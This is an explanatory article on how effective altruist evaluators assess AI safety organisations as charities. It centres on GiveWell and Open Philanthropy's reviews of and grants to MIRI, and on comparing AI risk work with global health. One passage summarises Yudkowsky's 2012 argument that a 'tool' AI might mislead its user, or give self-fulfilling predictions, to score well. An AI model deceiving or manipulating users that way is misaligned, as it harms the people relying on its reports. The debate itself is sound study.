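# How effective altruists evaluate AI organisations as recipients of charitable money

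## How effective altruism judges charities, and why AI organisations were hard to judge

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. Its roots go back to 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. The movement took shape in the late 2000s. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, told AFP (The Standard, 2026) that its three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of worldwide harm, up to human extinction. The third cause includes work on the dangers of advanced AI.

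Evaluators and grantmakers direct much of the movement's money. Evaluators research charities and recommend some to donors, while grantmakers decide which projects to fund from a pool of money. Evaluators developed their methods on global health programmes, where donors can count what their money bought and researchers can measure how many people survived. These methods were poorly suited to AI organisations, which came later.

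### GiveWell's criteria

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell. Charity ratings at the time looked mostly at overhead and executive pay. GiveWell wanted to know how much good a charity did with its money, and to publish the reasoning in full. In its first year it held an open application round and reviewed 59 applications in global health and development. The questions it now puts to a charity, as set out in GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2025), include these:

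- Does the programme work? Staff look for rigorous academic studies, then check whether this charity runs the programme well.
- What does a dollar buy? They estimate a cost per life saved, or a gain in income per dollar, and warn readers not to take the figure literally.
- What would more money do? This is room for more funding, the extra money an organisation can use well. GiveWell has more than once withdrawn a recommendation because the charity had raised all it could absorb.
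- Will the charity share its records, including the bad news, and let GiveWell publish them?

GiveWell at first hoped to find charities whose own data made a convincing case. By the time it published *Updated thoughts on our key criteria*, more than 13 years ago, it no longer expected to and relied on independent studies instead. In August 2022 it published a further condition that a top charity must have a high likelihood of significant impact, rather than a low likelihood of enormous impact. That year it dropped four deworming programmes, as Green (2022) reported in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* for the news site Devex. Deworming is cheap and may raise incomes a great deal, but it may also do very little. The 2022 condition would also rule out nearly all work on AI risk, whatever its merits.

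### From trial results to a cost per life saved

The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of providing one net at about $6, and the average cost per life saved at $5,500 for the money GiveWell directed to the foundation in 2022–2024. Most of the work of evaluation is getting from the cost per net to the cost per life saved.

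It starts with randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets nets and researchers compare the groups afterwards. GiveWell relies on a review that pooled such trials, by Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018), in *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*. Handing out nets cut malaria cases by about 45%. Staff then adjust that result for local conditions, such as mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide, and build a chain of estimates for each country. The chain for Uganda comes from GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023):

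| Step | Estimate for Uganda |
| --- | --- |
| Size of grant (arbitrary) | $1,000,000 |
| Cost to deliver one net | $4.25 |
| Share of nets in use | 63% |
| People sleeping under each net | 1.8 |
| Share of those people under five | 17% |
| Children under five protected | about 45,000 |
| Years of protection per net | 2 |
| Yearly malaria death rate without nets | 0.64% |
| Reduction in that rate under a net | 51% |
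| Cost per death averted, first estimate | about $3,400 |
| Cost per death averted, final estimate | about $5,000 |

If about 45,000 children are protected for two years, and the nets reduce an annual death rate of 0.64% by 51%, the grant averts a little under 300 deaths, at a cost of about $3,400 each. The cost rises to $5,000 mostly because the estimated benefit is cut by 32% to account for other funders. If GiveWell had not paid, another donor might have bought some of these nets. Because GiveWell did pay, that donor can spend the money elsewhere, which economists call fungibility. What remains after the cut is the grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it.

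To compare nets with programmes that do other kinds of good, GiveWell assigns each outcome a weight. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, and averting the death of a child under five from malaria counts as 116. On that scale, nets in Uganda came out at 15.5 times the value of giving the money to poor households, GiveWell's benchmark at the time. Staff think the true malaria death rate could easily lie anywhere from 0.3% to 0.9%, and varying that input alone moves the estimate from 8 to 21 times the benchmark. About a third of the modelled benefit in Uganda is extra income later in life. The Happier Lives Institute, which ranks charities by their effect on wellbeing, argued in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* that GiveWell had barely justified that part.

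Even these estimates are uncertain, but evaluators can check them against evidence and correct them. Before making its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), GiveWell reviewed campaigns it had already funded. Staff used a national household survey to compare families living near each other on either side of a province border, where only one side had just received nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that infections and child deaths were lower on that side. Staff also learned that nets in the DRC wear out as much as a year before the next delivery, so GiveWell funded more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each, and lists the ways the estimate could be wrong.

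### Why education charities dropped off the list

Education is the more useful comparison for AI, because evaluators using this method rejected nearly all education organisations, although the organisations had plausible aims and plenty of data.

Around 2008, GiveWell reviewed American school charities and invited 113 organisations to apply. Fifty did, 12 became finalists, and staff decided that three had supplied enough evidence to assess. Selection bias was the usual problem, because families that seek out a charter school or a tutor probably differ from those that don't, and their children might do better anyway. One of the three, the Children's Scholarship Fund, offered part-tuition scholarships to private schools, but lottery data indicated that the winners gained almost nothing. GiveWell recommended the other two, the charter school network KIPP and Teach For America, which places recent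 graduates as teachers in low-income schools.

A wider search of American social programmes by GiveWell (2010) had similar results. GiveWell rejected more than fifty at the first check, including the drug-education programme DARE, because the summaries of their evaluations reported no significant benefit. Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit young first-time mothers, had been tested in several randomised trials with over ten years of follow-up, but it had little room for more funding, according to GiveWell's *United States Equality of Opportunity Charity* (2011). In 2011 GiveWell put American programmes aside because it had found none that matched its best international ones on either evidence or cost. It thought the main reason was that poor Americans are far better off than poor people elsewhere.

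Pratham, which teaches basic reading and arithmetic to millions of Indian children, was the only education charity working in poor countries to get near the top of GiveWell's rankings. GiveWell's *Top Charities* (2011) listed it as a "standout", a rank below the top charities, alongside KIPP's Houston schools. Neither is listed now, and all four of GiveWell's current top charities work on health.

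The reason is that GiveWell looks for outcomes, such as earnings, health and teenage pregnancy, whereas trials of schooling usually measure outputs, such as test scores and years in class. GiveWell's 2018 review, *Education in Developing Countries*, found only two randomised studies that followed pupils in primary or secondary education through to their earnings. The better one, in Ghana, offered secondary school scholarships to a third of 2,064 students who had won places but not enrolled. Among those on vocational courses, scholarship winners earned 24% more than non-winners, but the result was only just statistically significant, even by a loose standard. GiveWell judged the evidence on earnings "too thin to draw general conclusions".

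Others think this is too strict. In *Education*, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, models how higher test scores affect adult income and discounts the result for weak evidence. *Gatekept*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, tries a similar conversion and estimates the value of structured lesson plans with teacher coaching at 4 to 13 times GiveWell's benchmark, against a funding bar of 6 times. The same post reports that the underlying evidence is unstable. After fifteen years, the Ghana scholarships had raised incomes by 11%, up from 2.5% at an earlier follow-up. Roughly half of the gain came from winning government jobs that somebody else would otherwise have held. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have paid for a study of whether researchers could trace children from a preschool trial in Mozambique, and that follow-up is now under way.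 Following up participants seems the right response to a missing link between output and outcome, when there is time.

### Choosing a cause area

GiveWell's criteria compare charities whose results fit on one scale. They don't tell a donor whether to look at malaria, farm animals or AI in the first place. For that, effective altruists use a test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, neglectedness is how little money and work already go to it, and tractability is how far extra effort would get. One common version turns the test into a product:

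good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three factors stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the middle terms cancel. Neglectedness is included because money usually has diminishing returns. A million dollars is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year and a 0.01% increase for one that spends $10 billion. Fundraisers also use the test informally. Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955*, an appeal for malaria charities, argues that the disease kills a child every minute, that funding has stalled for over a decade, and that eradication is possible.

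AI risk scores very highly on importance if one accepts that the technology could end or permanently damage civilisation. Around 2010 hardly anyone was paid to work on it, and people could only guess at its tractability. A high score for the cause also doesn't show that any particular charity within it is a good one to support. Karnofsky complained in 2010 that people were too quick to conclude from the value of reducing extinction risk that existing charities working on it were the best ones to support.

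### What the organisations do, and what is missing

The organisations at issue differ a good deal, and so does what a reviewer can see of their work.

| Type | What it does | Examples | What a reviewer can see within a few years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research institute | Studies how to make AI systems safe | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research | Papers, software, other researchers' opinions |
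| Policy group | Advises governments or campaigns for rules | Centre for the Governance of AI | Reports, meetings, changes in law |
| Training programme | Brings new people into the field | MATS | Where the graduates work |
| Regranting fund | Collects donations and passes them on | Long-Term Future Fund | The list of grants and the reasons given |
| Capabilities laboratory | Builds more powerful AI, often with safety research alongside | OpenAI, Anthropic | Products, published safety tests and policies |

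Everything in the last column is an output. The outcome donors care about is a lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. The same gap between outputs and outcomes keeps education charities off GiveWell's list, although researchers can measure the outcomes of schooling if they wait until the pupils grow up.

Waiting doesn't help with AI, because there is only one world and a catastrophe would happen at most once. Evaluators can't use a lottery to give a safety institute to some worlds and not others, or compare provinces on either side of a border. If a catastrophe never comes, a safety organisation may have prevented it, or the danger may never have been real. GiveWell can look up how many Ugandan children die of malaria, but there are no past frequencies to consult for AI catastrophes.

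Karnofsky faced this problem in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Donors had asked several times whether to support it. Karnofsky thought AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. In the comments, Karnofsky explained that the problem was having no sense of the probability at all, not that the odds were low. Given high confidence in the figure, Karnofsky said, it would be worth paying to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. Nick Beckstead replied that one can often be sure a probability is above some minimum without knowing what it is, and that ignoring the risk is also a choice. Karnofsky answered that no minimum felt safe for the Institute's chance of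 success. Beckstead has a point about the risk itself, but it is much harder to set a minimum for the chance that one small organisation will reduce it.

Few people were in a position to judge. Karnofsky, for example, wrote in the same post that his knowledge of the subject came from two blogs and conversations with the Institute's president. A malaria evaluator can ask epidemiologists who have no stake in the grant, but someone able to assess an AI safety research agenda usually works in the field and may be a colleague, friend or competitor of the applicant.

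Grants to AI organisations may also do harm. Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce extinction risk ended up causing extinction. A bed net that nobody hangs up wastes six dollars, but safety research can speed up AI development by making systems more useful, and a laboratory that donors fund for its caution can push its rivals to hurry. An evaluator may therefore be unsure whether a grant does good or harm, and how much, and GiveWell's chain of multiplications doesn't handle that uncertainty well.

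AI organisations are now somewhat easier to judge. In 2010 there were no advanced systems to study, but researchers can now test safety methods on working models and publish the results, which gives reviewers better outputs to assess. Reviewers still have to use their own judgement to decide how much a good paper lowers the risk.

### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

A commenter on the 2010 post said that AI risk did not suit GiveWell's standard methodology. Karnofsky agreed and said he hoped to expand the kind of work GiveWell did. GiveWell did this in September 2011 with GiveWell Labs, a research arm that could consider any cause and did not require a proven programme. Some people disliked the change. The archive of Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts* lists a June 2012 post by Karnofsky titled "Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction".

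Labs needed a donor willing to take such risks, and found one in Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. It looked for opportunities that were longer term, harder to assess and harder to explain than GiveWell's, and it chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It still works with GiveWell, and is paying $212 million of the $276 million for nets in the Congo with Good Ventures' money.

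GiveWell went back to global health and development. Most AI organisations seeking charitable money now deal with one or more of the other bodies below.

- GiveWell recommends and funds health and development programmes, and GiveWell directed about $427 million to them in 2025.
- Coefficient Giving makes grants in both global health and catastrophic risk, mainly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money.
- Giving What We Can, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched in 2009, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income. Giving What We Can (2025) also evaluates the evaluators and grantmakers on whose advice it relies.
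- EA Funds runs several pooled funds, among them the Long-Term Future Fund for catastrophic risks.
- Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which accepts smaller donations.
- Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to promise part of what they make from selling their companies, and researches where they might give it.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators state how much they value successive dollars to each project, and an algorithm combines their statements into grants, a procedure known as the S-process.

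## Expert review of one research institute: the Singularity Institute, later MIRI

The Singularity Institute, an AI research institute founded in 2000, took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy evaluated it five times between 2010 and 2019 and published their reasons each time. Their judgment changed from no recommendation to grants of several million dollars, although most of the experts who advised on the grants remained doubtful about the research.

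### First contacts

After turning the Institute down in 2010, Karnofsky asked whether it could use more money, a standard GiveWell question, and did not get a clear answer. In a January 2012 comment under GiveWell's original post, he wrote that the Institute had implied in a first interview that it had no room for more funding. Its representatives had since implied the opposite, he wrote, but had shown no interest in giving him details.

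An Institute employee complained on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, that the person Karnofsky had interviewed organised a summer programme for students and knew nothing about the finances. Karnofsky replied that the Institute's president had arranged the meeting and corrected the notes before publication.

The same staff member argued that GiveWell's method could never recognise an exceptional charity, and that a century earlier it would have led GiveWell to reject the eradication of smallpox. The example came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had made a narrower point. Karnofsky had published illustrative calculations in which nearly all charities were close to average, with almost no chance that one was vastly better. Shulman thought the calculations should give exceptional charities a higher probability, because history contains examples of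 them, but he had not said that GiveWell would have refused the smallpox campaign. The comparison is also a weaker objection than it sounds, because doctors a century ago already knew that the smallpox vaccine worked. An evaluator could have asked what it would cost to vaccinate everyone, but could not have asked anything so definite about a theory for making future machines safe.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

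The launch of GiveWell Labs brought the Institute within GiveWell's scope, and in May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. By then he had read most of the Institute's public writing and argued with many of its supporters, including Jaan Tallinn, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published.

Karnofsky understood the Institute's case as follows. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and it will be powerful enough to reshape the world to get the highest score. Most utility functions would be disastrous for humans, so somebody must first work out the theory of how to build an AGI with a "Friendly" one.

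Karnofsky thought this plan would fail even if the Institute carried it out well. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched on its machine, even after 100 of the world's most able and experienced people had checked a formal argument that it was Friendly. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values, written the right ones down incorrectly, or given the machine a faulty picture of the world. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them, and this plan allowed no test.

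Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool" as opposed to an "agent". Both use data to calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and the user decides. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows the best one, and has no goal that would lead it to trick the driver into taking it. He believed that nearly all software could run this way, that an AGI probably could too, and that people could use such a tool to help solve the rest of the safety problem. The Institute had published almost nothing on the idea, and seemed to assume in its papers that an AGI would be an agent.

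He also doubted that a theory written in 2012 would matter by the time anyone built an AGI, because specialised AI would probably have changed the world first. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Overall, he guessed that the Institute would not change the risk of extinction, and that if it did, it would increase the risk.

Karnofsky spent the rest of the post on the organisation. GiveWell normally judged charities that repeated an activity with a record of success, so it did not need to say much about the people running them. The Institute had no such activity, so Karnofsky felt he had to judge its staff. He found their arguments vague and their endorsements weak. The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the Institute, but he could find no statement in which either accepted its specific views. Staff and supporters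 seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, yet they had few achievements and had passed up chances to test their abilities, for instance by making something commercially useful. Much of their time went on blog posts and rationality training instead of research. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, the Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft.

GiveWell did not recommend the Institute, and Karnofsky wrote that withholding money from it would probably do more for its mission than giving. He suggested that donors who cared most about this cause could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor names a recipient, and wait for a better option. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He said that stronger achievements or endorsements, or a good answer to his objections, would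 change his mind, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised reply.

### The replies

Before the post appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, read a draft and told Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in the Institute's writing. In a harsher comment, Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had only recently acquired a donor database, a strategic plan, expense tracking and proper bookkeeping, all of which *Nonprofits for Dummies* recommends, and that lack of money had not been the obstacle to many of them. When Muehlhauser phoned the Institute's advisors, most said the Institute had never asked them for advice.

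Muehlhauser (2012) gave the full answer in July, in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague and said that writing them up properly took money. He also accepted that the Institute should probably close if somebody launched a more effective and equally flexible rival, but thought it easier to reform an existing group that already had donors and researchers. In the comments, the Institute's side explained that the board had disclosed the theft even though it expected to lose donors as a result. No accountant had yet audited the books, and the Institute was trying to hire a bookkeeper so that an audit would be possible.

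Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, responded to the tool argument in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky 2012). He wrote that "show the user a plan" sounds safe until someone tries to write the program, though he did not say that tools were a bad idea. A machine can't examine every possible plan, so its designers have to decide how it searches. It also has to model the user to explain the plan, and the designers have to define a good explanation. If they reward accurate predictions, the machine may give predictions that come true because the user believes them. For example, a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease might be told that death is certain, give up and die, making the prediction accurate. If the designers reward good outcomes instead, the machine may mislead the user to bring one about. Yudkowsky concluded that a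 safe tool would need much the same research, and the same kind of researchers, as a safe agent.

Yudkowsky also denied that the Institute had been negligent, because prominent AI researchers had proposed many different solutions to the problem and few if any had proposed Karnofsky's. He argued that most software already acts without waiting for human approval, as when a car's stability control adjusts itself or a trading program buys and sells within microseconds. He allowed that a tool might be the right design, and acknowledged that other parts of the critique still needed an answer.

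In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the proposal more precise using AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by adding up the predictions of an enormous number of programs. Nobody knows how those programs represent the world, he said, so a user couldn't look up what a policy would do to people. AIXI also can't be given a goal about the outside world, only one about its inputs, which Yudkowsky described as an unsolved problem.

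Karnofsky was right that the Institute had assumed AI would be an agent without arguing for it, but his alternative, AI as a tool, also assumed that people would be able to read a machine's reasoning. Muehlhauser also objected that somebody would build agents anyway because they are more powerful. AI companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks on their own, so this objection has held up better than the hope that AI would stay a tool.

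The two sides also disagreed about what to compare the Institute with, and neither persuaded the other. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky thought it was enough to show that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that the Institute compared well with others working on it. Karnofsky compared the Institute with every charity that asks for donations. He granted that some of his criticisms lost force if the Institute's mission was to reduce AI risk by whatever means worked. But he argued that an organisation with such a broad mission gives donors less to check, so it should have to be more impressive.

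### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky advocated funding work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) traced the change mainly to a question he had been asking since 2007: why did so few people with relevant expertise share the Institute's worries? In 2012 he had assumed that the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and he suspected that one of these was the difference between tools and agents.

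A longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, describes how Karnofsky lost that belief. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He found that their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI but more clearly. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead it got a good deal of praise, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the AI researchers whose criticisms he saw used the tool argument. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

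Technical progress also counted against his view. He had thought it unlikely that agents would be easier to build than tools, or that a system's workings would be very hard to inspect. Both looked much more likely after the success of deep learning, which trains large networks on data instead of having programmers write the rules, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. He still saw some potential in tools.

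He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. This was a large change from 2012, when he had counted the lack of outside endorsements heavily against the Institute. He did not think he had been unreasonable, since he had changed his mind in response to new evidence, not after finding a logical mistake. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had closer ties to effective altruists, and he considered whether his social circle had influenced him, but judged it a minor factor.

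Karnofsky had changed his mind about the cause and, to a lesser extent, about MIRI, which he thought had become better organised. The value of MIRI's research was still an open question. Open Philanthropy now had to ask experts to assess it, but Karnofsky, its director, had just concluded that there was no established field to draw them from.

### The 2016 review

Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky in the comments on the 2010 blog post, led the investigation. In 2013 MIRI had given up most of its public outreach to do full-time mathematical research on what it called agent foundations. It spent $1.65 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy found the research so hard to judge that it set up a special process for it.

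MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially good. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, partly because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle, such as a claim about the value of a digit of pi too far out to calculate. The fifth concerned how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

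Open Philanthropy then collected opinions in several ways:

- Four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared out four of the papers, so that two of them reviewed each one in detail.
- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy published their anonymous reviews of the three finished papers.
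- The newest result, called logical induction, was still confidential and had no write-up. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, who both wrote reviews.
- Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safe AI, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff.

Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors finished with a day-long meeting.

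Reviewers thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. An exception was the paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reasoning about a system's own computations, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done. An unfinished paper by Vadim Kosoy divided its reviewers. The advisors' comments suggested that an intelligent graduate student might produce the five pieces without supervision in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would get substantially more done. The estimate doesn't cover everything MIRI did in the period, but it is still low for a selection of the institute's best work.

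The advisors also generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk, though some thought a version of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued it well. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement still looks sound, since the leading AI systems of the past decade have all come from deep learning.

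Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more back-and-forth than they had time for. If that was true, a donor could learn very little from a poor review. But any research group could make the same excuse, and Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the Institute avoided tests. Dewey's 100 hours are better evidence than the short reviews because they included the long conversations that MIRI had asked for. Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced at the end.

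MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative, found the criticisms reasonable, and noted that its own predictions had mostly come true, though it had made them with low confidence. But it defended two papers that the reviewers had thought unimportant, because they had led directly to logical induction. It suggested that either it had explained them badly or nobody could have seen their importance from the papers alone.

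### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed most of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI could have used the money, since its executive director, Nate Soares, said he would stop spending extra time on fundraising only with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. Open Philanthropy instead gave $500,000 for one year because it had doubts about MIRI's research.

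Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five papers. It thought its own assessment might be wrong and that few other funders would support such unusual work. MIRI brought new people into a very small field and was more pessimistic than other researchers about standard approaches to safety, so it might notice problems they missed. It had been writing about how to give AI the right goals since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the advisors and decision-makers thought this deserved some support. MIRI had also helped to start other organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time senior staff had spent on the review.

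Open Philanthropy also criticised MIRI for having little practical experience of machine learning and for communicating undiplomatically, which had sometimes made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. It thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible. It chose the amount that would best signal its attitude, and expected to give similar sums to good, though not the very best, academic researchers in the field. The experts' opinions ruled out the largest grant, but nobody calculated what a dollar to MIRI would achieve. GiveWell does this for bed nets with a chain of estimates.

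A renewal the next year was likely. After two years, Open Philanthropy wanted to see a stronger case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### The larger grants

In October 2017, before two years had passed, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget.

| Year | Grant | Per year | What decided the amount |
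| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Doubts about the research, set against MIRI's other contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | $1,250,000 | One very favourable review, and less concern about signalling |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | about $1,330,000, on top of the 2017 grant | A committee's combined judgements |

The favourable review concerned logical induction, which MIRI had now written up. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and improves those probabilities with more computation. Open Philanthropy explained that the reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered an outstanding researcher, both by reputation in machine learning and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody like that who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several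 other grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

The balance of the advisors' opinions had not changed, and Open Philanthropy remained sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now found it easier to believe that the research had a real chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. That could be enough for a funder that practises hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few great successes. Such a funder cares less about average opinion than about whether a well-qualified person sees something exceptional. The weakness of this approach is that a funder who asks enough experts will probably find an enthusiast even for poor work. Open Philanthropy partly guarded against this by saying that it would not generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone.

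Open Philanthropy made the 2019 grant without a new technical verdict. It wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that its committee for effective altruism support had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It added money to the grant that November and gave a further $7.7 million in 2020. Its published reasons became much shorter as the grants grew, and a donor who wanted to know why MIRI deserved this much would have learned more from the review that accompanied the smallest grant.

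### Judges from a rival school

The four advisors of 2016 had research programmes of their own. MIRI pointed out that all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on machine learning safety, and that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund similar work. Amodei worked at OpenAI and Olah at Google Brain, both laboratories building AI with deep learning. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it and its advisors had an intuition that safety research works best alongside cutting-edge machine learning, whereas MIRI's agenda was based on the assumption that the theory had to come first. So when the advisors rated MIRI's agenda below other research that Open Philanthropy might fund, they were partly restating an existing disagreement.

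The group was small and its members knew one another's views. Amodei had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique, and he and Steinhardt had joined Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Christiano had worked with MIRI, which was another reason for preferring papers by newer staff. Of the advisors, he had thought about these problems longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the work better than the others. He might also have been more sympathetic because he had collaborated on it, and the review provided no way to separate the two explanations.

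The advisors may still have been right. A computer scientist can judge whether a proof is difficult or original without caring about AI risk, and the outside academics mostly agreed with the advisors on this. Relevance is harder to judge because it depends on how people will build advanced AI, which the rival schools disagreed about. The advisors' most useful statement about relevance was that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced advanced AI within 20 years. A donor could accept this without joining either school, and then decide how likely deep learning was to succeed. Donors could not apply their own estimate in this way if they were given only a rating of MIRI's agenda against other agendas.

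Open Philanthropy's three tests for its 2017 reviewer were a sensible response to the problem. It used them to choose someone whom machine learning researchers respected and who also took AI risk seriously, so the reviewer was less likely to defend MIRI's school of thought out of loyalty. But the reviewer's name and arguments stayed private, so other donors had to take the judgement on trust.

### MIRI today

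MIRI no longer focuses on the kind of research that the 2016 review examined. According to MIRI (2025), it focused on technical work from 2000 to about 2022. It has since turned to warning the public and governments about the race to build superintelligent AI. MIRI's updates show that its 2026 output includes a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and a memo on China's willingness to negotiate about AI.

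MIRI's *Top Contributors* still lists Open Philanthropy as its largest donor, at $15.9 million in total, followed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, at $5.4 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $3.4 million. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser. In December 2025 it hoped to raise $6 million and raised about $3.4 million, made up of $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and to finish it with $10 million in reserve, before counting the fundraiser. Its middle estimate for the 2026 budget was $8 million, which left it short of its goal of two years' reserves. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists another anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave at least $500,000 in 2026.

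MIRI has fixed one of the faults Karnofsky raised in his critique. Outside accountants now audit its books, and its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* (2026) gives an unqualified opinion on the previous year's accounts. Its main work is harder to check than in 2016. Mathematics professors could at least judge whether MIRI's proofs were original, but they have no special ability to judge whether a public warning makes governments more careful.

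## Comparing AI risk work with global health in a single calculation

Open Philanthropy decided how much to give MIRI without estimating what each dollar would achieve. But a donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets has to compare them, and several people have tried to do so by calculating the expected value of each, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For AI risk the calculation is short, and the result depends almost entirely on one input that people have to guess.

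### Lives, risk and cost

cost per life saved = cost ÷ (people at stake × reduction in the probability of catastrophe)

Suppose a $1 million grant to a safety institute lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 in 10 million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the grant saves 800 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 100 million, it saves 80 lives at $12,500 each.

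The comparison with global health uses GiveWell's averages for 2022–2024. Across its four top programmes, the cost per life saved ranges from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bed nets.

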